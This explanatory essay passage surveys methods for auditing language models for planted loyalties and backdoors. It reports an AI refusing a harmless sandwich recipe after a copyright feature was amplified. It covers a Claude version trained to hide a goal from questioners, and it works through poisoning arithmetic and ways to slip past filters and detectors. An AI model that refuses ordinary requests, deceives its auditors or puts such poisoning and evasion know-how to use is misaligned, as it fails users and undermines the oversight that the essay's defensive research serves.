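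Ordinary preferences show how much an auditor can miss by starting from the base model. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo 3 7B fine-tuned on conversations to choose a random popular butterfly. It chose the monarch all 30 times. When they rephrased the request as 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, it still chose the monarch 93 percent of the time. Asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of attempts, but in only 13 percent when the question was about something like a raffle ticket.

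They call the butterfly preference deep and the number preference shallow. Across 4,442 such requests, the pretrained model had a deep preference on 9.8 percent and a shallow one on 8.0 percent. After all post-training, the figures were 12.6 and 38.9 percent. Comparing the final model with the pretrained one would therefore reveal mostly shallow preferences, which depend on the wording, and few of the deep ones. But not all the deep preferences were inherited. Even among the deepest in the version fine-tuned on conversations, only 62 percent matched the pretrained model's favorite answer.

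### Comparing models from different developers

If another company trained a model on different data, that data may not include the text that favors X. A crosscoder can compare that model with the reference even if their architectures differ, because both models can process the same passages. But the standard crosscoder is biased toward shared features, as explained earlier.

In simulations, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced the problem to limited space in the dictionary. With 4,096 places for 450 true features, the exclusive features (those belonging to only one model) were much like the shared ones. With 1,024 places for 700 true features, the exclusive features became active too often, apparently because a feature got a place only if it covered several unrelated things. The problem is serious even when the models are closely related. In *Delta-Crosscoder*'s tests on ten models with planted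 behaviors, one standard crosscoder identified the behavior in five models and another in four.

Jiralerspong and Bricken got around this by dividing the dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, set $I_A$ belongs to model A, set $I_B$ to model B, and set $I_S$ to both. The loss, leaving out an auxiliary term, is

$$L = \lVert a^A - \hat a^A_{I_A \cup I_S}\rVert^2 + \lVert a^B - \hat a^B_{I_B \cup I_S}\rVert^2,$$

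where the subscripts show which features the crosscoder may use for each reconstruction. A limit on the number of active features, about 200 at a time, replaces the penalty. Features in $I_A$ have no direction in model B, so nothing in training pulls them toward a meaning that the two models share.

They trained this crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats, and matched up passages because the models split text into tokens differently. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, Qwen's side contained the Communist Party feature described earlier, along with narrower ones about Taiwan, Hong Kong and accusations of Chinese "debt trap" diplomacy. Llama's side contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

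In the other comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, the researchers unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Auditors hope for results like this because nobody had to suspect the behavior in advance.

They then checked that the political features did what their labels suggested. Across 30 prompts, strengthening the Communist Party feature made Qwen's answers more favorable to the party, and the exceptionalism feature had the corresponding effect on Llama. Neither feature had much effect in the other model. When asked about other countries, the steered models still drifted into talking about the Communist Party or the United States, so the features were not about propaganda or patriotism in general.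 These checks show that amplifying a feature can change answers, but not how much the feature affects ordinary answers, which is what favoritism scores measure.

The method is also somewhat unreliable. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese topics in only two or three. In a simulation with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, the dedicated version found more of them than the standard one but usually produced more false positives. Because real models also differ in many irrelevant ways, Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen and then testing each lead.

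Its advantage over the standard crosscoder is not settled either. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) measured how much an intervention meant to improve one model's tool use spilled over into the other model. The spillover averaged 8.9 percentage points with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

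The crosscoder could also miss a narrow loyalty for more basic reasons. It accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in the two models' activations. Leaving out a rarely active feature adds little to the reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to learn it. And if the loyalty's trigger never appears in the web text and chats, its feature may never activate.

### Training one model to imitate another

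Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, turned this weakness into a method for finding triggered behavior. To check a reference with it, the auditor puts the reference in the suspect's place and chooses another public model as the "anchor". They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, minimizing

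$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\lVert h^{\text{anchor}}_l(x) - h^{\text{suspect}}_l(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ on the last token of the prompt. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior. It gets no practice on prompts that contain the trigger, so there the two models should come apart.

The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how far the activations diverge. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. An AI model wrote them without being told about any trigger, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They express each divergence as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The table shows their results for some of the suspects. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behavior.

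| Suspect | What sets off the behavior | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Planted backdoor | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| Planted backdoor | The user claims a federal role and asks for a policy position | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.01 | −0.25 |
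| DeepSeek 7B | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.85 | −0.27 |

All eight planted backdoors stood out, and so did related prompts. For the first backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, so an auditor who had never thought of the exact trigger would still have a clue. The policy backdoor, which makes the model favor redistribution of wealth when the user meets both conditions, stood out least. It is also the one most like a political loyalty.

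The signal for the two Chinese models was much weaker. Neither of the groups relevant to DeepSeek ranked in the top ten of the 518. About 26 groups would land in the top 5 percent by chance, so an auditor without a hypothesis would probably have overlooked the topic. The sensitive topics stood out for Qwen, but this comparison cannot establish that anyone planted the behavior.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. Trying this on the Harry Potter backdoor damaged it, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion is difficult. However, one of their settings casts some doubt on this, because it produced a backdoor that still worked 48 percent of the time while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to thirty-first. An attacker might accept a loyalty that works half the time for many purposes.

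The method will not find a preference that is always active, because the anchor would learn it too. It also assumes that the anchor is clean, because a triggered loyalty that both models shared could cancel out here too. The anchor can in principle come from another family, but for the two Chinese models the researchers used anchors from the same family as the suspect. An auditor worried that a loyalty was planted at the start of a lineage would need an anchor from outside it, and would then need a reason to trust that model.

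### Independence instead of trust

Programmers have faced the same regress. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described an attack on compilers, the programs that turn human-readable source code into software a machine can run. Thompson's altered compiler adds a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles that program. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can then remove the tricks from the source code, so that reading it reveals nothing wrong. Comparing the new compiler with its parent doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because both contain it.

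David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, checks a suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, T, with a different history. The auditor first uses T to compile A's source code. The result is a working copy of A, but its bits differ from the original because T generates different machine code. The auditor then uses this copy to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with, the output matches, bit for bit, what A produces from its own source code. T may have faults and even backdoors, as long as none affects how it compiles A. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The auditor therefore needs two compilers that the same attacker is unlikely to have reached, but neither has to be beyond suspicion.

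Language models can't be checked this exactly. Random starting weights, the order of the data and rounding errors on parallel hardware all affect training, so in practice two runs do not match bit for bit. Their behavior can also differ widely, as it did among the poisoned base models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that differed only in their random seeds. Two uncompromised models from different developers will disagree far more than the outputs of two uncompromised compilers, so a mismatch does not by itself indicate a planted loyalty.

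The analogy also fails because a model has no readable source code. Wheeler's test establishes that a program corresponds to its source code, which people can then read. The closest equivalent for a model is its training data, which is too large to read and is where the attacker may have planted the loyalty. A second developer who trained on the same data would reproduce any loyalty planted there, so the second model has to be trained on independent data.

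### How independent two models are

Suppose that each of two models has a 1 percent chance of favoring X, and that a comparison would always reveal a loyalty that only one of them has. If the chances are independent and the models match, the probability that both are loyal is

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.99^2} \approx 0.0001,$$

or 0.01 percent. Now suppose that half of the 1 percent comes from a source that reaches both models. The probability after a match is then about 0.5 percent, roughly 50 times higher. Adding a third model would hardly lower it if the same source reached that one too.

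Public web text is the most obvious shared source. Material planted in public code repositories, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, could reach any developer who collects code from them. Avoiding the same documents may not be enough, because different documents can express the same opinions, especially if one campaign produced them all. Ceron and colleagues chose three models to minimize overlap in their training data, yet the political positions in the pretraining corpora were still closely aligned.

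Some models are also built from other models. The DeepSeek model with the Communist Party feature started from Qwen3-8B's weights, so the feature could be inherited, although Jiralerspong and Bricken describe it as a replication in a separate Chinese model. A finding in both models is weaker evidence than a finding in two unrelated models would be, and neither model is an independent anchor for auditing the other. Developers can also create a less visible link by training on text that another company's model wrote, which may pass on that model's preferences.

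Models from different developers may also be linked through shared suppliers. Two developers may buy example conversations from the same contractor, or use the same AI model to judge which answers are better. Parikh suspected that OLMo's preference in running shoes came from AI judges, and a judge used by several companies could give all their models the same preference. Public documentation rarely lists suppliers in enough detail for an outsider to rule out such a link.

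How much independence an auditor needs depends on the attack they are concerned about. If an employee of one developer might have planted the loyalty, almost any model from another company is independent enough, provided it was not derived from the first developer's models. If a government might have seeded the public web, the auditor could use an older model whose data predate the campaign. Pythia, for example, was trained on a corpus from 2020. But a model that old has no training data about recent companies and politicians, and is much less capable than a current reference, so the comparison would cover fewer subjects.

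### Which model is biased

Even when a difference between two independent models is reliable, an auditor cannot tell from it which model is at fault. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, an auditor who trusted Llama would report that Qwen favors the Communist Party, while one who trusted Qwen would report that Llama favors the United States. Because the crosscoder treats the two models alike, its results support both reports equally well.

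For some questions, the auditor can use an outside standard to tell how biased each model is. Suppose a neutral model would pick company X on 50 percent of matched questions, and the reference picks it on 64 percent while an independent model picks it on 50 percent. The whole 14-point difference then comes from the reference's bias toward X. If the scores were 57 and 43, half the difference would come from the reference's bias toward X and half from the independent model's bias against it. No such standard exists for how favorably a model should describe a government.

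Comparing the reference with more models can help, but only if most of the models are neutral. If four independent models pick X about half the time and the reference picks it 64 percent of the time, the reference looks suspicious. But if a shared source has moved four of the five models to 64 percent, the neutral model looks suspicious instead. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work in which different models often gave the same answers to open questions, so agreement among models is weak evidence of neutrality.

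A difference is still a useful lead. Once a comparison points to X, the auditor can question the reference about X directly and search its training data for text that mentions the company.

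## What the training data can show

If someone planted a loyalty through the pretraining data, the documents that carried it are in the corpus, even if the loyalty cancels out when an auditor compares two models. An auditor can therefore use the corpus to check the reference without finding a second model to trust. The planted documents are hard to find, because a frontier corpus contains tens of billions of documents and an attacker may need only a few hundred.

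### What data access adds to an audit

Anthropic tested the value of data access in March 2025 with a blind auditing game. Its researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams that did not know the goal tried to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the goal was to please reward models, the AI models that score answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, taught Claude about them, and then trained it to hide the goal when questioned. The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not.

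The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game cannot show which mattered more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the successes mainly to the data. This is plausible because text that teaches a model about 52 biases has to mention them.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools were key to success, as was semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. The developers had used this task to improve the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

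### A loyalty that questioning missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger compared questioning a model with reading its training data, this time to find a secret loyalty. They used about 60,000 synthetic conversations to train Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters to have the loyalty to a politician described earlier. The models also learned to refuse users who were not extreme or who supported somebody else. In new conversations with extreme supporters of the politician, all three models encouraged the user about 70 percent of the time. They almost never encouraged other users.

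Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first, auditors know only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second they know that these can include secret loyalties. At the third they also know what activates the loyalty. At the fourth they instead know the principal, the politician the models are loyal to, and at the fifth they know everything. At the first three levels, five standard questioning techniques never exposed the loyalty. Knowing the politician helped, but even then no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time.

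An automated auditor given full information elicited the behavior from the trained models in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations. It also got loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations with the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty training. That model apparently went along with extreme users no matter whom they supported. An auditor can distinguish this from loyalty by substituting other politicians for the principal. When Lamerton and Roger did so with the 7B model, answers about the real principal stood out on three of four scoring scales.

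Reading the training data required far less prior knowledge. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of several training mixtures and asked a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalty or politics. The table shows the three mixtures in which ordinary conversations heavily outnumbered poisoned ones. The last column gives the number of poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100.

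| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among them | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.25 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.125 |

Across the three samples, the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40 percent of the poisoned conversations and 2 percent of the ordinary ones. These are small numbers, but Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. At the same three doses, questioning the models exposed the loyalty at most 3.3 percent of the time, even when the auditor knew the politician.

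The poison was unusually easy to recognize because it showed an assistant encouraging violence, whereas a web page praising HP's printers would not get a 5. The poison was also far more concentrated than it would be in a pretraining corpus. Even the lowest share, 3.125 percent, is about 30 times the 0.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues used to plant brand preferences, and about 20,000 times the 0.00016 percent at which 250 documents planted a backdoor in a 13B model. A random sample of 100 documents would have about a 10 percent chance of including any poison at 0.1 percent, and about a 1 in 6,000 chance at 0.00016 percent.

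Complicated behavior may at least leave an auditor more evidence in the training data. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence made the 7B model declare its love for the politician. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000. If pretraining works similarly, a loyalty that depends on the model's judgment would require more poisoned text than a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

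### What a filter lets through

Developers filter their corpora before training, and a filter that removes nearly all poison sounds like strong evidence that the reference is clean. Banerjee and Aarne show with simple arithmetic why it is not. Suppose that 250 documents averaging 1,150 tokens have to survive, or 287,500 tokens in all. If the filter catches a share $r$ of the poison, the attacker must submit

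$$N = \frac{287{,}500}{1-r}$$

tokens. A filter that catches 99.9 percent forces the attacker to submit about 287 million tokens, or 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne assume a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's material is then 0.00029 percent of the corpus. With a filter that catches 99 percent, 29 million tokens are enough.

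The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which favor the attacker. The 250-document result comes from a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the imagined model is almost 400 times larger. Favoritism may also take more text to plant. Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model shifted after training on 520,000 poisoned tokens, and to get that many past a 99.9 percent filter, an attacker would have to publish 520 million. The calculation also assumes that the developer collects everything the attacker publishes and discards none of it as duplicate text.

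The formula also favors the defender by assuming that the filter catches each document by chance, so the attacker has to add more documents to make up for those caught. An attacker who knows what the filter looks for could write 250 documents that all pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filtering methods secret.

Their figures also leave out false alarms. If the filter wrongly removes 1 percent of harmless text, the developer loses a trillion tokens, and a stricter setting would lose even more. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even fairly good filters would make the resulting model less capable, which gives developers a reason to loosen them.

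The rejected text can still be useful to an auditor. At 1,150 tokens per document, the corpus contains about 87 billion documents. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of the attack's documents lets 250 through, or about one in every 350 million documents that remain. The other 249,750 are in the rejected text, where they make up about one document in 3,500 if the filter's false alarm rate is 1 percent. An auditor who looks for clusters of similar documents should therefore begin with the rejected text, if the developer has kept it.

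Auditors also need to know whether the filter works as well as the developer believes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples and seeing whether the filter catches them. If it catches 3,000 out of 3,000, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99.9 percent of that kind of material. The result does not extend to kinds of malicious material not among the planted samples.

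Running a language model over the surviving corpus would not solve the problem either, because it would flag too many harmless documents for anyone to pick out the poisoned ones. With the rough error rates from Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a monitor that read all 87 billion documents would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned ones, along with 1.7 billion harmless ones.

### Searching for a named principal

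An auditor who suspects a particular beneficiary has far fewer documents to search. If one document in 100,000 mentions company X, that leaves 870,000 documents, and the same monitor would falsely flag about 17,000 of them. If all the poisoned documents mention X, about one flagged document in 175 would be poisoned, and the flagged set would be small enough for a second model and then people to check. Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search as an open problem, but a more tractable one than filtering for every possible attack. An auditor can work through a list of governments, companies and executives that would have reason to plant a loyalty.

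The search has to cover nicknames, translations, product names and the names of executives. It should also cover the principal's rivals, because a corpus that praises X may praise every company in the industry. A measure that Ceron and colleagues used for policy issues would work for companies too. If $S$ documents support a position and $O$ oppose it, its score is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

If 600 documents favor X and 400 criticize it, X scores +0.2. A rival with 500 of each scores zero. Six favorable documents and four critical ones would also give +0.2, so an auditor should report the counts along with the score.

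Errors in labeling can create or hide a slant. When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that people had already labeled, it identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. A balanced collection could therefore have appeared to lean right. Their corpora appeared to lean left, so this error probably made the skew look smaller than it was. Labeling is hard for people too. Two annotators who judged the same documents agreed closely about environmental policy but only moderately about financial policy.

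Ceron and colleagues analyzed random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 documents per dataset, because processing the full pretraining corpora would have taken too much computing power. Samples of that size are large enough to measure a slant that affects a few percent of documents. But an auditor would have to sample about a billion documents to have a 95 percent chance of including even one of 250 poisoned documents among 87 billion.

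An auditor who already has examples of the suspected material can search a whole corpus for overlapping text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media. The same technique can trace an answer to its source if, for example, the reference praises X in an unusual phrase that the auditor can search for.

A search by name can also return nothing when the data did cause the preference, as with the brands that Parikh found OLMo had learned to recommend. The auditor would then need a method that measures how training examples affect the model, whether or not they mention the name.

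### Tracing a preference to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's prediction would have changed if one training example had been missing. For a training example $z$ and an answer $z'$, the usual estimate is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, and $\nabla L$ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that error fastest. If this direction is similar for the training example and the answer, learning the example also makes the answer more likely, and the example gets a high score. The matrix $H$ describes how the error curves around the trained weights, and its inverse corrects for the error being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. $H$ is far too large to invert for a language model, so every practical method approximates it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a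 minimum of the error, which is rarely true for language models.

Researchers had largely not verified whether high-scoring pretraining examples are the responsible ones until Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a certain property removed. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences must have mattered for those. They then checked whether influence functions gave high scores to the removed sentences.

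For each question they compared a correct sentence $s^+$ with a nearly identical wrong one $s^-$, and ranked the training examples by

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-).$$

An auditor could do the same with a brand preference, using "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. Text that is only about printers should raise both scores, so its effect should largely cancel out.

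The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", which allow only certain quantifiers, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring training examples had the removed property. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure for the largest model was 30 percent. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly because the deciding word was in the sentence. For facts about the world, such as which country a capital belongs to, influence functions reached at most 35 percent with one corpus and 26 percent with another.

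Facts are probably the closest of these to a loyalty. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top examples mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and just 19 percent mentioned both. Some fragments, such as a city name and a date, scored too high because they were so short. An auditor tracing a preference for HP might therefore get a list of pages that mention HP in passing, with the planted comparisons further down.

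Sindlinger and colleagues trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about an 18,000th of the imagined frontier corpus, and scored samples of about 5 million sentences. They cite earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another study they cite, the standard score picked out text related to general concepts in the question. A score built around the target trait found the relevant text more directly, so it may work better for favoritism.

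Researchers disagree about whether influence functions improve on keyword search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that each method has outperformed the other on some benchmarks, and finds that redundant and distracting documents make attribution less accurate. Redundancy is likely in a poisoning attack. If 250 documents carry the same message, removing one barely changes the model, so each can have a low influence score even when the group determines the model's behavior.

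*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids estimating $H$. It adjusts copies of the model in opposite directions with respect to a generated sentence, then ranks training samples by how much the model's error on each one changes. The demonstration used a model trained from scratch for the purpose. A high score from any of these methods is a reason to investigate a sample, but it doesn't establish that the sample caused the behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

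### Retraining without the suspected source

The direct way to test a suspected source is to train a model without it. If a preference for X disappears when the auditor leaves out a set of websites, those websites probably caused it. Retraining a frontier model for an audit is impractical, so the auditor trains two small models, one with the suspected source and one without.

This worked well for some kinds of grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model picked the right sentence 86 percent of the time when the choice depended on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative. When trained without the sentences that used such words correctly, it fell to 54 percent, close to guessing. All their experiments took 1,730 GPU-hours, which is little compute by the standards of AI development.

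Removing facts was harder. They deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, and any that mentioned only one part if that part's name was fairly rare. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts they tested, and the retrained model lost only 261 of them. It evidently learned the rest from related text or from documents the search had missed. So an auditor who removes every page that praises X, retrains the model and still finds the preference has not shown that those pages were harmless.

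A test on a small model can also miss an effect that a larger model would show. In the grammar experiments, removing the relevant sentences generally had a larger effect as the models and their training data grew. For reflexives, the smallest model did slightly better without those sentences. The results on brand preferences are more encouraging, because Graf and colleagues' smallest base model picked up about as much bias as their larger ones.

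The auditor must also avoid losing the poisoned documents when shrinking the corpus. A random sample of 100 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 trillion would contain, on average, a quarter of one document from a 250-document attack. One solution is to keep the whole suspected source and shrink only the rest. The source would then be a thousand times more concentrated than in the original corpus, so a positive result would show that it can produce a loyalty, but not how much it contributed to one in the original training run.

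An auditor who trains only one model per condition could also easily mistake chance variation for the effect of removing a source. Models that differ only in their random seeds can behave very differently, as the poisoned base models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed per condition and acknowledge this weakness.

### Traits the data do not show

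In the cases so far, an auditor could in principle have recognized the responsible text by reading it, but that isn't always possible. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait anyway. For example, the Qwen model described earlier came to prefer cats after fine-tuning only on number sequences. An auditor who searched those sequences for "cat" or read them carefully would find nothing.

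The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains. A likely reason is that the trait corresponds to a small change in the teacher's weights, which slightly affects everything the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate that writing through a similar change, which also gives it the trait. In a student with different starting weights, the same change would have a different effect. The condition applies only when the data has no meaningful connection to the trait. Ordinary prose can pass a preference from one model to an unrelated one through its choice of topics and words.

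Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised parent could pass its favoritism to its successors this way. The shared-weights condition helps an auditor decide where to look. Suppose a developer trains a new base model from random weights and includes text written by last year's assistant. If that assistant favors X, it may have recommended X in some of the text, and searching for X by name could reveal this. The hidden form of transmission should not work here, because the two models do not share starting weights.

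Suppose the developer pauses a training run, turns the current checkpoint into an assistant, and uses the assistant's writing for mid-training of the same checkpoint. Because the two models share a starting point, the assistant could pass on a trait through text in which nobody can see it. If the auditor's reference is the base model that comes out of mid-training, any trait passed on this way is already in the reference and will cancel out of any comparison with later versions. The auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote each synthetic document. A tamper-proof data log would record this. Without one, the auditor cannot tell whether the model that wrote the text shared a starting point with the model trained on it.

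An attacker might exploit such effects. Banerjee and Aarne cite poisoned data that got past a judge that had been told exactly what to look for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues report that models learned planted responses from less than 0.005 percent of the tokens in their pretraining corpus, even though the responses appeared nowhere in it. A developer also cannot count on clean examples to dilute the poison, because Clarke and colleagues found that adding them can sometimes strengthen its effect.

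Large-scale searches of training data rely on language models to rate documents, and these models can be compromised too. An auditor who uses a relative of the reference may be relying on a model that favors X to find text that favors X. A rater from another developer is safer, but its independence is open to the same doubts as that of any other second model.

Retraining can still expose a trait that no one can see by reading the data, but only if the auditor starts from the checkpoint the teacher was trained from. The auditor then repeats the later training twice, once with the synthetic text and once without it. A small model trained from scratch would not share the teacher's starting weights, so it would probably not pick up the trait even from the suspect text, and the auditor would wrongly clear the data.

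## Testing the reference model directly

An auditor who has only the reference's weights can run the model on any text, read its output probabilities, examine its activations and train it further, but cannot search its training data or retrain it from scratch.

### Why a base model is hard to question

The usual reference is a base model, which continues text instead of answering as an assistant. If an auditor asks whether it prefers company X to its rivals, it may write another survey question or the reply of a forum user who hates X. Its output depends mostly on what kind of document the prompt resembles. Tam's base model wrote as a conservative think tank after one opening and as an abortion-rights supporter after another.

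A loyalty may also stay latent until post-training creates the assistant, as the planted command largely did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

One advantage of base models for an auditor is that they have usually had little or no training to refuse questions, deny having preferences or present both sides. The auditor can also measure the probability the model assigns to any given continuation, without asking it questions.

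### Completion probes with matched names

To look for favoritism toward X, the auditor can write a sentence about a company, insert different names, and check whether the name changes what the model expects next. One such sentence might be "The inspector found two minor faults at the ___ plant and decided that the company had been", with "careful" and "careless" as the possible next words. For company $p$ and sentence $t$, the score is

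$$s_p(t) = \ln\frac{P(\text{careful} \mid t, p)}{P(\text{careless} \mid t, p)}.$$

The auditor subtracts the average score of comparable companies on the same sentence, then averages the result over many sentences.

The company's name should be in the prompt rather than in the scored words, because a famous name is a likely next word whether or not the model favors the company. Scoring the brand names that follow "The best printers are made by" would partly measure how often each brand appears in text. With the name in the prompt, the same words can be scored for every company. Scoring ordinary words also avoids a problem in Bladon and Bent's forced-choice test of countries, where one base model gave almost no probability to the letters A and B. The comparison companies should resemble X in industry, size, country and news coverage.

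In an invented example, an auditor tests 20 companies on 200 sentences each, and X scores 0.30 above the others with a standard error of 0.10. On a sentence where a neutral model would give the two words equal odds, a difference of 0.30 raises the probability of the favorable word from 50 to about 57 percent. The difference is 3 standard errors from zero, and a model neutral toward X would produce a result at least that far from zero by chance about 0.27 percent of the time.

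That looks convincing until the auditor allows for the other 19 companies. If all 20 were treated alike and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5 percent threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{20} = 0.0025 = 0.25\%.$$

X narrowly misses the threshold. The auditor should then write 400 new sentences and test X again. The larger sample would reduce the standard error to about 0.07, so if the difference is still 0.30, the result would pass even a correction for 1,000 companies. The new sentences need to differ substantially from one another, because small variations on one sentence provide little independent evidence.

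However, a result that misses the threshold does not show that the reference is clean. With the same correction, the confidence interval for X in the first test runs from about 0 to 0.60. An X of 0.60 would raise the probability of the favorable word from 50 to about 65 percent, so the reference could still have a bias of 15 percentage points. The auditor can call the reference clean only if, for every company on the list, the upper end of the interval is below the largest favoritism they are willing to overlook.

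### Telling loyalty from knowledge

A model may predict good news about X because X has a good record. It also represents well-known companies and politicians in more detail than obscure ones, so a strong internal response to a name may show only that the model recognizes it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they searched weight differences for triggers. In some backdoored models, the trigger ranked first or second among all tokens. It ranked just as high in the control models, which were trained on text containing the trigger but had no backdoor. The method had found words the model had learned to recognize, and the researchers conclude that an auditor must still check whether a candidate trigger activates the behavior.

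The equivalent check for a suspected loyalty is to vary the facts and the name separately. The auditor writes one description of a reliable printer and one of an unreliable printer, and attaches each to X and to a rival. A model that relies on the facts should rate the unreliable printer poorly under either name. If X's name still improves the rating, the auditor has found favoritism, although it may only reflect X's reputation. Cases where the truth is unflattering to X are more informative. A model with more knowledge of X should describe a documented scandal in more detail, while a loyal model might play it down.

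The distinction doesn't hold if the attacker planted the loyalty as false facts. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models favored HP because their training data contained claims that HP's printers were better. Such a model may treat X and its rivals alike whenever the prompt supplies the facts, and favor X only when it has to rely on what it learned in training. The auditor therefore needs some prompts that leave the facts out, and an outside source to check the model's factual claims against.

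### Giving the reference a clean post-training

The reference has no assistant to test, but an auditor can create one by fine-tuning a copy of the reference on ordinary conversations that they have checked themselves and that do not mention the principals. No published study appears to have proposed this test for a reference, so the case for it is inferred from experiments with other aims.

Experiments suggest that training a base reference model briefly on clean data before testing it could be informative and require few examples. Gupta and colleagues needed only about 200 ordinary examples to make a base model follow misleading hints in chat format. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, clean post-training removed most of the chance variation among the poisoned 4B models, so an auditor who tested only the base models might have cleared one by luck.

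The auditor cannot copy the developer's post-training exactly, but an outside attacker, like the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, does not know how the developer will post-train the model. The planted behavior therefore has to work under many possible recipes, probably including the auditor's. This argument fails for an insider who knows the recipe and can design the loyalty around it.

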